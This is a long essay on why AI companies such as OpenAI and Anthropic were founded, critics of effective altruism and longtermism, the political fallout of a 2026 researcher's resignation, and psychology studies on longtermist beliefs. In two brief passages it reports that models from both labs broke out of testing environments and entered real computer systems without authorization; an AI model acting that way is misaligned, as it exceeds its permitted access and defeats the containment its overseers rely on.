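Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained several times why a company so worried about AI builds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave authoritarian governments to develop it, but that rushing to build it would be reckless. Anthropic instead aimed to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would compete with it on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

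The benefits Amodei has in mind are for people living now or soon. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. The dangers he lists are losing control of AI, its use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. These benefits and dangers would be important even without counting trillions of future people.

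His dilemma describes the choice facing all the democracies together well, but it doesn't fit one company. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still be building AI, so humanity would not have lost the benefits and authoritarian governments would not have been the only ones developing it. Amodei made a similar point in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes the basic development of AI and many of its benefits as seemingly inevitable because market forces drive them. On that view, Anthropic's existence has to be justified by its effect on how carefully everyone builds AI, including any extra haste it causes.

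Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that developing AI carefully makes a difference. He joined the field in 2014, hoping to speed up medicine, and was soon haunted by the question of whether to work in it at all. Part of his answer was that developers can change the probability of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them, and whether people lose control of it depends on how developers train it and whether they can see what it is doing.

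He is surely right that care matters. But if the risk depends on what builders do, it also depends on how many of them are racing, and starting another company adds to that number. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google, OpenAI's former executives started Anthropic, and Musk later started an AI company of his own, which added three competitors to the one that first worried people.

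Public essays are weaker evidence about motives than private emails. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that people consider Amodei a key figure in effective altruism's early days, although he now denies any link. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", which gives him good reason to keep his distance. So he might leave the far future out of his essays even if it mattered to him. Still, the reasons he gives would be enough by themselves, and he was already avoiding that style of argument in 2024, before those attacks.

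### The prophet problem

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that one reason he didn't talk more about the wonders AI might bring was to "avoid grandiosity". He was often turned off when AI company leaders and public figures who worry about AI risk talked as if it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world, or to see practical technical goals in religious terms. He also disliked the "sci-fi" tone of people who discuss uploaded minds and space exploration, which Bostrom's largest population estimates rely on.

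This is a striking complaint from somebody in his position, and it's largely the same as Torres's. But while Amodei rejects the idea that one person or company will save everyone, he doesn't reject the third premise of the founders' argument. He could sincerely dislike the idea of a savior and still think his company should be in front because it is more careful than the others.

Amodei's later writing shows how hard the tone is to avoid. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. But he also described AI as a rite of passage that will test who we are as a species, wrote that humanity "needs to wake up", and said he was focused "day and night" on steering us away from disaster. If the danger is as great as he thinks, that may be an accurate description of his job rather than a grandiose one.

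The essay also addresses the moral premise behind the license charge. Amodei warns that people who consider no action too extreme, because humanity's fate is at stake, provoke a backlash. He adds that governments may coerce people who doubt the risks and turn out to be right, and that regulations often backfire. These are good reasons for restraint, but they mostly concern what works. He leaves open much more significant action if the evidence of danger becomes stronger, so a critic who wants a limit that holds however high the stakes won't find one in this passage.

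### Arguments that bend too easily

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote about a related weakness in "Galaxy brain resistance" (2025). He worries that some styles of argument, longtermism among his examples, are so flexible that clever people can use them to justify whatever they had already decided to do.

If someone defends a decision by its effects in a thousand years, nobody can check whether she is right. She can also pick, from countless possible futures, one in which her decision turns out well.

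"Better us than them" is flexible in the same way, but it doesn't depend on distant effects. At OpenAI it supported first publishing research and later withholding it, and first a non-profit and later a company with investors. A second, third or fourth laboratory can use the argument equally well. Founders can always point to a less careful rival, or say that one might appear.

Founders would find it harder to adjust this argument to suit themselves if they said in advance what would make them stop. OpenAI's promise to help a rival was an attempt at this. A founder could also name a level of danger at which she would stop building even if her competitors carried on. Without such a commitment, the reasoning that led her to join the race will also keep her in it, and nobody, including her, can tell whether she still believes it or has just become used to winning.

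### Critics outside the companies

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the founders prophets and thinks their prophecy is good for business. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), he argues that they make themselves look indispensable by warning of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology that might cause it. He interprets Altman's public statements as claiming that "we're the only ones responsible enough to handle it", though in the sentence he quotes, Altman says only that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) likewise describes "a new breed of prophets" in the AI industry.

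O'Sullivan thinks this is all about profit, but the emails make that hard to accept as a full explanation. In 2015 OpenAI had no product to sell, and in 2017 its founders were arguing about dictatorship in messages they had no reason to think would impress customers. They were also thinking about money, as Sutskever and Brockman admitted. Belief and self-interest favoured the same actions most of the time, so it's difficult to tell which one motivated the founders.

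His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He returned, and board members who had opposed him resigned. Six years earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had wanted to make sure that nobody could control the company alone. The board had the formal power to remove the chief executive, but it could not make Altman's dismissal last.

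O'Sullivan also says that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance and content moderators traumatised by the material they review. He connects this to effective altruism, in which, he says, a small chance of global catastrophe can outweigh present harms. This is the neglect half of the license charge. He acknowledges that the American executive order on AI covered civil rights and labour, but says its strongest obligations applied to the largest models. That shows what the government treated as most urgent, but not that warehouse workers would have received more protection if nobody had worried about extinction.

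His case depends partly on doubting that such AI is near. He notes that researchers have, since the mid-twentieth century, kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, and he treats superintelligence as theoretical. That was already a risky argument in 2025. A month later, Amodei reported that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their programming to AI, and progress has been rapid since then.

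O'Sullivan's objection to the word "inevitable" is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how close the technology is. Powerful AI may be near because a few companies have spent enormous sums on it, and they could have spent less. Garrison Lovely argues in "The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable. It's Just Profitable.", an article from his 2026 book, that stopping the race is entirely possible but business interests stand in the way. If he is right, the founders are partly responsible for making their first premise plausible, since Altman, for one, helped make AI harder to stop after deciding in 2015 that nobody could stop it.

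The founders can answer that no single company could have stopped AI development either, since Google was going to continue whether or not OpenAI existed. That's true, but the first premise, that AI development can't be stopped, also rules out stopping it by agreement or by law. People who accept that premise have little reason to try.

Williams directs the criticism at effective altruists themselves. He thinks they are too closely tied to the AI industry to stop it, and too open to handing the future over to AI, so humanists should take the lead instead. His fear that the companies have too much influence over the movement is compatible with O'Sullivan's fear that the movement gives the companies too much influence over government. Williams too wants more trustworthy people in charge, but they wouldn't have to build a dangerous machine to lead the opposition to it.

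### The book Musk recommended

In August 2022 Musk shared a post about MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and wrote, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." Critics often cite this as proof that longtermism guides the most powerful people in technology. The book's argument rests on the huge number of people who may live in the future, unlike the arguments in the OpenAI emails and Amodei's essays.

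But the endorsement came seven years after Musk helped to found OpenAI, so the book can't explain that decision. He had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* much earlier, in a post that O'Sullivan quotes. He took from it that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a danger that people already alive have good reason to worry about.

Musk said the book matched his philosophy, not that it had changed his mind. That fits better with the suspicion that longtermism attracts people who already want to shape history than with the claim that it makes them want to, but one short post is weak evidence for either. We can't tell from it whether he would have acted differently if he had never heard of future generations, and his emails suggest that his rivalry with Google would have been enough to motivate him. In December 2018 he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of remaining relevant without drastic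 change and lamented that "humanity's future is in the hands of" someone whose name is redacted.

### Asking the government to stop them

The founders' best reply to the charge of self-importance is that they have asked other people to restrain them. In his first email to Musk about the project, Altman promised to "aggressively support all regulation". But in his next email, he suggested that they hold back a letter calling for regulation until the project was under way.

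Amodei has gone much further. In January 2026 he wanted limited rules that imposed the least burden necessary, though he accepted that some would have to bind every company. He also listed a "rogue corporate actor" alongside dictators among those who might use AI to dominate the world. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two Hobbits try to rouse before an army cuts down his forest. By September he was calling for companies to slow down. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

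Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company was preparing to go public and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. Karpf was not reassured that Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal. He thought people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

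A leading company may well benefit if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead. It can also afford lawyers and safety tests that a small competitor can't. But the waiting period would apply first to the company with the strongest model, and its rivals could use those months to catch up. Giving the government power to block training is an even bigger sacrifice. Someone who thought ordinary rules shouldn't apply to him would be unlikely to ask for an official who could overrule him.

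The proposals also follow from the founders' own argument. If a company builds AI only because others will do so anyway, a law that binds the others removes its excuse, so it should strongly want that law. It can campaign for the law while building AI without hypocrisy, just as a driver can keep up with traffic while campaigning for a lower speed limit. But a company that merely found the argument convenient could also support a law it never expected to pass. A company's sincerity will show in how hard it fights for particular bills, especially ones that would make it lose its lead, and in what it does if they fail. Amodei's November essay lists steps Anthropic has already taken voluntarily towards his principles. These steps are some evidence of sincerity, though Anthropic can reverse them, as OpenAI did with its plan to remain a non-profit.

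Binding limits would answer much of the charge that the founders have given themselves license to act, since they would no longer be the only judges of what the stakes allow them to do. But the limits would not show that the founders were right to start the companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic made the race faster, a law in 2026 can slow it from now on but cannot recover the time already lost. The founders would still have to defend their original belief that they could be trusted more than the people they set out to beat.

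## The political attacks of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing pretraining research, the work that first makes large AI models capable. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) quotes him as adding that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing stunt."

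Coxon was talking about the lives of people alive now. Yet within a week the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism by name, and critics on the left and right had asked who appointed its followers to speak for the future.

### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without authorization. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

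Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, replied that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. The blogger paddo (2026) concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* that the disagreement had never been about the facts.

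That may be true inside Anthropic, but President Trump disputed the facts. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on September 14. "The whole thing is a hoax." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes what his officials did next. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness. By September 17 there was a series of memes that, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), cast effective altruists as the enemy.

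The officials had some basis for the connection. Effective altruists have paid for AI safety research for years, and many work at AI companies. Coxon spent his formative years among rationalists in London, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that Josh Marshall cites at Talking Points Memo. But the label was also a convenient target. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left and their average age was 32. Forlini thinks opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit a much wider anxiety before it led to legislation.

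If so, it may not have worked. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI grew during the campaign. But one poll can't show that hostility grew, and Coxon's posts could explain any rise.

### One complaint, several culprits

Shyam Sankar's essay appeared in The Free Press on the day Trump spoke to Huang. Sankar called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and said its followers were trying to restrict readers' access to the century's most important technology. He wrote that the only thing these people agreed on about the future was that "you should not be in control of it", so he compared them to Lenin's vanguard, who would chart the course while everyone else complied.

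Lenin's party seized the state and suppressed its rivals, whereas people who want AI regulation are asking legislators to pass laws, and voters can remove those legislators. Sankar has a better point about money. Compact's *misanthropic altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, which buys influence that no voter approved. But if Congress passes no laws, the decisions stay with the unelected executives of a few AI companies.

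Critics on the left cast the rich as the few who would decide humanity's future. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published by The New Republic that October, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves". On this account, the philosophy only excused an existing desire for wealth. This explanation fits some donors badly, such as Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Someone who only wanted an excuse to hoard money could have found one that let them keep it.

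Sankar thinks effective altruists are obstructing the AI industry, while Gyauch-Lewis thinks they serve its owners. Each can cite real examples, because some effective altruists build AI and others campaign against building it. That makes it hard to treat the movement as one group with one plan.

In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) writes that the power of what he calls the "EA formation" needs checking. The term covers the philanthropists, rationalists, longtermists and AI safety researchers, along with parts of the leading AI companies, who share a style of reasoning. Rao has known many of them for nearly twenty years and likes them. He says their integrity equals or exceeds his own and their stated aims are mostly good. But he thinks they are good at expressing uncertainty within a model and bad at doubting the model itself. Someone might carefully lower her estimate of the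 probability of a catastrophe from 80% to 60% without asking whether people from another moral tradition would set up the problem that way, or "who is entitled to perform the prioritization".

Rao's criticism is unfair to the philosophers, who publish long lists of the weaknesses in their own arguments. But Rao is partly right about how they handle disagreement. If longtermists allow for moral uncertainty, as Avital Balwit says they do, they treat a critic's view that ethics can't be calculated as one more input to their calculation.

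Rao's objection is about who has the legitimacy to decide, and it would apply even if every effective altruist had good motives. Gyauch-Lewis questions the donors' motives, so that objection would fail if they turned out to be sincere. Sankar does not separate the two objections. A reader who rejects his suspicions about what effective altruists secretly want can still ask why their priorities should count for more than her own.

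### The rich as history's greatest altruists

Alice Crary (2023) had already made a fuller version of this argument in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, and it hardly depends on motive. She grants that many longtermists are sincere and calls the suspected fraud at FTX a "sideshow". She thinks the movement would be corrupt even if everyone in it obeyed the law.

Part of her complaint applies to any large foundation. Wealthy donors can decide what counts as good and reshape public life while answering to almost nobody, and the public helps pay through tax exemptions. If a donor gives away $100 million that would have been taxed at 40%, voters lose control of $40 million that their representatives could have spent.

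Crary also argues that longtermism flatters its donors. She says it doesn't question the economic system that made them rich, so they can see themselves as "world saviours" singled out by their success, instead of as people complicit in that system's injustices. She extended the point to effective altruism in general in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary 2026), a talk she gave in April 2026 and posted in June. By treating investment as the model for all good giving, she said, effective altruism encourages the very rich to think of themselves as "the greatest altruists in human history". She quoted Elon Musk's remark that his own businesses "are philanthropy".

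It's easy to see how the arithmetic could have this effect. If it costs $4,000 to save a life, a billionaire who gives $1 billion saves 250,000 people, and a nurse who gives $3,000 a year for forty years saves 30. If the number of lives saved measures how good a person is, he is more than 8,000 times as good as she is, regardless of how he made the money or whether he misses it. Effective altruists can reply that the numbers are for choosing between charities, and that their best-known pledge asks the nurse and the billionaire for the same tenth of their income. That is a fair reply about the theory, but Crary offers no measurements of whether donors understand the numbers that way.

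Crary's other main charge is that this kind of giving leaves institutions alone. When Ord and MacAskill discuss climate change, she says, they consider clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, all within the existing economy. MacAskill writes that solving the problem requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because MacAskill then recommends donating to effective non-profits. Her dismissal seems too quick, since a campaign that closed Shell would make a large change to the economy, whoever paid for it.

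The charge that longtermists leave institutions alone looks even weaker after September 2026. Crary says longtermists make the race to build AGI look like philanthropy. That fits Musk's remark well, but it doesn't fit Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she also discusses. He wants governments to halt AI research and, if necessary, destroy rogue data centres by air strike.

### Who may decide?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised the question of legitimacy from inside the field. Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they start by calling the study of global catastrophes vital. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which defines existential risk by the loss of an enormous amount of future value, as utilitarians, transhumanists and longtermists understand value. In the 2024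 version, they object that most people don't share those values, and that the approach suits elites who are adding to the danger.

Under Bostrom's definition, a billion contented years with today's technology would be an existential disaster. If most voters wanted to ban some technology permanently, a researcher using this definition might have to record their choice as a catastrophe for humanity, overruling the people she claimed to protect.

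Legitimacy matters less for factual questions, such as how likely an engineered virus is to escape from a laboratory, which nobody should settle by vote. But the people who bear that risk should decide how much of it to accept, and in exchange for what. Stanciuc reports that Coxon made this point himself, saying that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such powerful AI. If Hubinger's 10% is right, the companies are imposing an expected 800 million deaths, nearly all on people who never agreed to the risk. The objection that a self-appointed few are deciding everyone's future is therefore much stronger against people who build AI than against people who warn about it.

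If AI development slows down, people will also be harmed, because some patients would die waiting for a cure that AI might have found sooner. Either way, somebody will be deciding for others, and democracies normally leave such decisions to elected governments. By that standard, the Trump administration has a better claim to decide than any philosopher or chief executive. Winning an election gives a president the authority to choose how much risk the country takes, but no special knowledge of how large that risk is.

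Letting the public set priorities also has a drawback, and Cremer and Kemp's critics can fairly object to it. Philanthropists are sometimes useful because they fund things before anyone else cares about them. A citizens' assembly in 2015 probably wouldn't have spent any money on AI safety.

### Doubting the message because of the messenger

Some critics inferred that what these people say about AI is false because their beliefs are strange. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings" and calls the prospect typical Silicon Valley hype, grounded in a particular set of beliefs. She says the claim that AI will greatly change work, the economy and world politics is rooted in those beliefs too. Maréchal's perspective is very different from Trump's, but her reasoning resembles his, since both invoke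 an ideology or a hoax instead of making an argument about the technology.

AI can change the economy without being sentient or omniscient, and anyone can check whether it is doing so by looking at companies and jobs. People also accept some of these ideas and reject others. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

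Crary doubts that language models will become agents, because an agent can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and she finds no reason to expect that of systems built on the frequencies of words. Perhaps they never will be agents in her sense. But some models broke out of their testing environments that summer, and a system that can break into computers is dangerous whether or not it can reflect on its reasons.

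Marshall was more careful. He admitted that he lacked the background to judge AI's dangers, and he found effective altruism's basic advice about charity almost impossible to disagree with. The number of AI pessimists from the surrounding subcultures still gave him "a lot of pause", though he refused to conclude from this that AI was safe. Duncan also looked at the people giving the warnings. He recounted abusive experiments, race science and salvation stories among the rationalists, and said this history mattered because people from that community were now asking for the public's trust.

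It does matter for trust, because few people can assess Hubinger's estimate for themselves, so they have to judge him and his colleagues instead. A group whose members have talked about the end of the world for twenty years may well overestimate its likelihood, and outsiders are right to lower the number. If they divide it by ten, the remaining 1% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade still comes to 80 million expected deaths. A critic would need evidence about AI to show that the risk is a "hoax".

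### The danger to people now alive

The simplest reply to all these critics is that people can worry about catastrophe without being longtermists. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Scott Alexander cited a forecast of a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2052, and told readers under about fifty that it might kill "you and everyone you know". He couldn't see why anyone would start instead with the moral value of people in the year 30,000. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* also holds that reducing existential risk seems important without any big philosophical ideas.

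Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work this out for the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take most of their estimates from Ord. For the next hundred years these are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

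0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = about 83%,

which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% per decade. World population should stay under nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine:

5/9 × 1.85% = 1.03%.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, after allowing for Americans who will die of something else first. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

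Ord is a leading longtermist, so a suspicious reader may want to change his figures. Someone who agrees with Trump about AI can remove Ord's 10% estimate for it. The chance of dying then falls to a little over 0.4%, still about four times the risk from cars. If all three estimates are ten times too high, the risk is about the same as from cars, and governments spend a great deal on road safety without relying on philosophical arguments. Shulman and Thornley compare Ord's nuclear figure with others, including their own estimate of 3%, and think it would be reckless to assume less than 1%.

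A government then has to ask whether it can reduce the danger at a reasonable price. American agencies often count preventing one death as worth around $10 million. Suppose some set of measures lowered the decade's risk by a tenth of a percentage point. With 340 million Americans, that would save

340 million × 5/9 × 0.001 = about 189,000 lives,

and on the usual valuation it would be worth paying up to $1.9 trillion. Nobody knows exactly what such a reduction would cost, but the benefit is so large that the measures could be very expensive and still pass. The sum doesn't count foreigners, let alone anybody born in the year 30,000.

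Governments can reach this conclusion more easily than donors can. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety work would save 3,400 American lives in expectation. That is about $294,000 per life, far less than the $10 million a government will pay. But donors can save lives for much less than $294,000 each by buying mosquito nets.

Alexander was more optimistic about the donor's case. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through ordinary charities, and he thought that money could probably buy a much bigger reduction in risk. On the cautious figures, $30 million buys less than a third of a one-in-a-million reduction. The argument from people now alive therefore works for governments across a wide range of estimates, but for donors only if the danger is fairly large.

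### What longtermism would still add

Alexander invented a choice to show where longtermists and other people would disagree. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain. The other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war because it would also stop future generations from being born. Alexander doubted that such choices often come up in practice.

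Shulman and Thornley found one that might: building refuges to help civilization recover after a disaster. A refuge for 10,000 people with a one in 1,000 chance of being needed would save ten lives in expectation, which an American agency would value at about $100 million. If the survivors rebuilt civilization and 10¹⁴ people lived afterwards, it would save 100 billion lives in expectation. A government that counts only its present citizens would not spend $1 billion on this refuge, although it would cost each American only about $3. Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists should try to persuade people to pay for such projects, and that governments should fund them when people are willing.

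MacAskill gave other reasons in a reply under Alexander's post. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he wanted to promote the goal itself, because the best means of reaching it may change. People who join the cause only to save their own lives might lose interest if AI progress slowed. They might also ignore a future in which humans keep control of AI and use it to lock in bad values permanently. Or they might decide that AI could make them immortal and try to speed up its development. Bostrom's 2026 models can support that conclusion when only people alive today count.

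He also doubted that fear of AI was the better message. In the surveys he cited, AI came last among about ten risks that people wanted the government to prepare for. That was in 2022, and after Coxon's resignation Alexander's approach looks more persuasive.

Shulman and Thornley's last proposal addresses the complaint about a vanguard. They concede that strong longtermism "overshoots", because a government that followed it would impose extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and voters would never accept that. So they ask longtermists to commit in politics to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, plus whatever the public is willing to pay for the future. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy.

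Even a small difference in risk matters a lot to a strong longtermist. If the democratic policy leaves the risk one in a million higher than it could be, and 10¹⁴ people might live in the future, the expected loss is 100 million lives. She would have to accept that loss because her fellow citizens are entitled to make the decision, a reason her calculation leaves out.

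## What psychology shows about vast stakes and self-image

An experiment could test whether longtermism inflates people's sense of their own importance. Researchers would give half of a large group the argument that trillions of lives depend on this century, and give the other half an equally stirring argument for another cause, such as ending malaria. Everyone would then estimate how likely their own actions are to make a lasting difference to the world. They would also judge some awkward cases, such as a founder who lies to investors to raise money for the cause. If the people who read the longtermist argument gave themselves more influence, or let the founder off more lightly, the critics would have good evidence. (The comparison group is needed because any moral appeal might make people feel important.)

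Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but psychologists have done several surveys and one experiment that come fairly close.

### "The world needs me"

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern*, asked 4,787 Americans online how strongly they agreed with longtermist statements when thinking about generations 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years away. About a quarter counted as longtermists, meaning that they agreed strongly about the nearest generation and no less strongly about the others. These were ordinary members of the public, who may not have heard of William MacAskill or effective altruism.

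The most relevant part of the survey measured agreement with statements such as "The world needs me and my efforts." Longtermists agreed more than other people, by 0.27 standard deviations in one study and 0.43 in another. At the larger gap, a randomly chosen longtermist would score higher than a randomly chosen non-longtermist about 62% of the time. The gap was 0.94 standard deviations for people who counted as longtermists on all five of the researchers' tests, but only 25 people did.

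This is the best survey evidence for the self-importance charge, but the statement is mild. A nurse or a parent of small children could agree with it. Someone who thinks the world needs her efforts may think it needs everybody else's just as much. Some of the gap may also come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement. That tendency can't explain the whole gap, because longtermists scored lower on a scale with items like "For me, what's right is whatever I can get away with."

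The researchers also measured narcissism, with items such as "I'm likely to become a future star in some area." People who held longtermist beliefs weren't detectably more narcissistic than people who didn't. But those who called themselves longtermists after reading a short summary of the philosophy scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, and people who offered part of a possible $10 bonus to a longtermist fund scored 0.28 higher than those who offered nothing. Syropoulos and colleagues suspect virtue signalling, meaning that the label and the donation appeal to people who like to be admired. They also mention earlier research linking narcissism to helpful behaviour, so donors to other causes might score similarly.

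A critic can reply that the worry is about people at the extreme, not the average person. If narcissism scores followed a bell curve, raising the average by 0.34 standard deviations would nearly triple the number of people more than three standard deviations above the old average. Real survey scores rarely follow a bell curve that far out, so the figure is only illustrative. Still, a small difference between averages could matter a good deal at the extreme, where some people who run companies may be.

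None of this shows that longtermism makes people narcissistic. Adult personality changes slowly, whereas Syropoulos and colleagues note that even a short exercise can shift people's longtermist beliefs. It therefore seems more likely that narcissists are drawn to the label than that adopting it makes people narcissistic.

### Who accepts harm for a greater good

Surveys give less support to the charge that concern for the future licenses harm. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) asked 542 Americans how much they cared about future generations and whether it is acceptable to harm a few people to benefit many. The answers were almost uncorrelated (0.01). People who cared more about future generations also tended to care more about how they would be remembered (0.36). When the researchers considered these motives together, people who wanted to leave a legacy were slightly more willing to accept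 harm, while concern for future generations still made no difference.

The survey is limited as evidence about self-image because none of its seven statements about the future uses the word "I", and several use "we". A person can wholeheartedly agree with the statement that we can do things to make the long-term future go better, for example, without having any opinion about her own influence.

Schubert and Caviola (*Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, 2024) developed one scale for expansive altruism, the belief that distant strangers deserve as much help as people nearby, and another for how much people care about getting the most good from their help. Effective altruism appeals to people who combine the two. Among the 542 Americans, acceptance of harm correlated more strongly with the focus on effectiveness (0.41) than with expansive altruism (0.08).

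A comparison of real altruists supports the same conclusion. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists were more willing than either other group to endorse harming a few to benefit many, and they cared less about reciprocity and deference to authority. Organ donors also care about strangers impartially, so impartial concern doesn't seem to be what makes people willing to accept harm. This fits the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, where a crude utilitarianism explained more than concern for the far future did. But agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire is very different from stealing, and the survey can't show whether effective altruism changed its members or recruited people who already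 thought this way. Caroline Ellison described such a change when she testified that she became more willing to lie at Alameda, but hers is only one case.

As for neglect, Syropoulos and colleagues gave 791 people 100 points of moral concern to divide among groups such as family, strangers, nature and future generations. The 138 who cared strongly about every future generation gave the future about 8 points, compared with 4 from everyone else. They gave less to people close to them (61 points instead of 70), but no less to strangers. In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) also found that people with longtermist beliefs were more concerned than others about outsiders alive today. These findings are reassuring, but someone who gives the future 8 points out of 100 is hardly a strong longtermist. A person who thought the far future mattered most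 might divide the points very differently.

Doing good might also lead people to excuse doing harm through moral licensing, psychologists' term for the tendency to behave worse after establishing that one is a good person. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, people who were first given the chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a job. Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 such studies in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, so the true figure is probably smaller. Someone who has pledged a fortune to humanity could well feel entitled to a few lapses, but a donor who has pledged as much to a hospital could feel the same way.

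### A page of MacAskill

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment in *Responsibility to future generations* (2024). They randomly assigned 3,175 Americans to six groups. One group of 555 read a 385-word passage from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and a comparison group of 552 wrote about their morning and evening routines. The passage raised people's sense of responsibility to future generations from 5.17 to about 5.35 on a seven-point scale, or 0.14 standard deviations. Its readers also offered a tree-planting charity 14 cents more of a possible $10 bonus, but chance could easily explain that difference.

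Of the other four groups, one wrote a letter to someone who would be 28 in 2050, another wrote about the legacy they wanted to leave, a third wrote about sacrifices made by earlier generations, and the fourth watched a one-minute video about preserving the Grand Canyon. All four appeals increased people's sense of responsibility at least as much as MacAskill's did. The letter had twice the effect of MacAskill's appeal and was the only exercise that clearly increased donations.

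This result counts against the claim that longtermist prose is unusually good at making readers feel that everything depends on them. But reading 385 words is very brief exposure compared with spending years among people who talk about little else. People can also feel responsible without feeling powerful, as when they worry about a sick relative.

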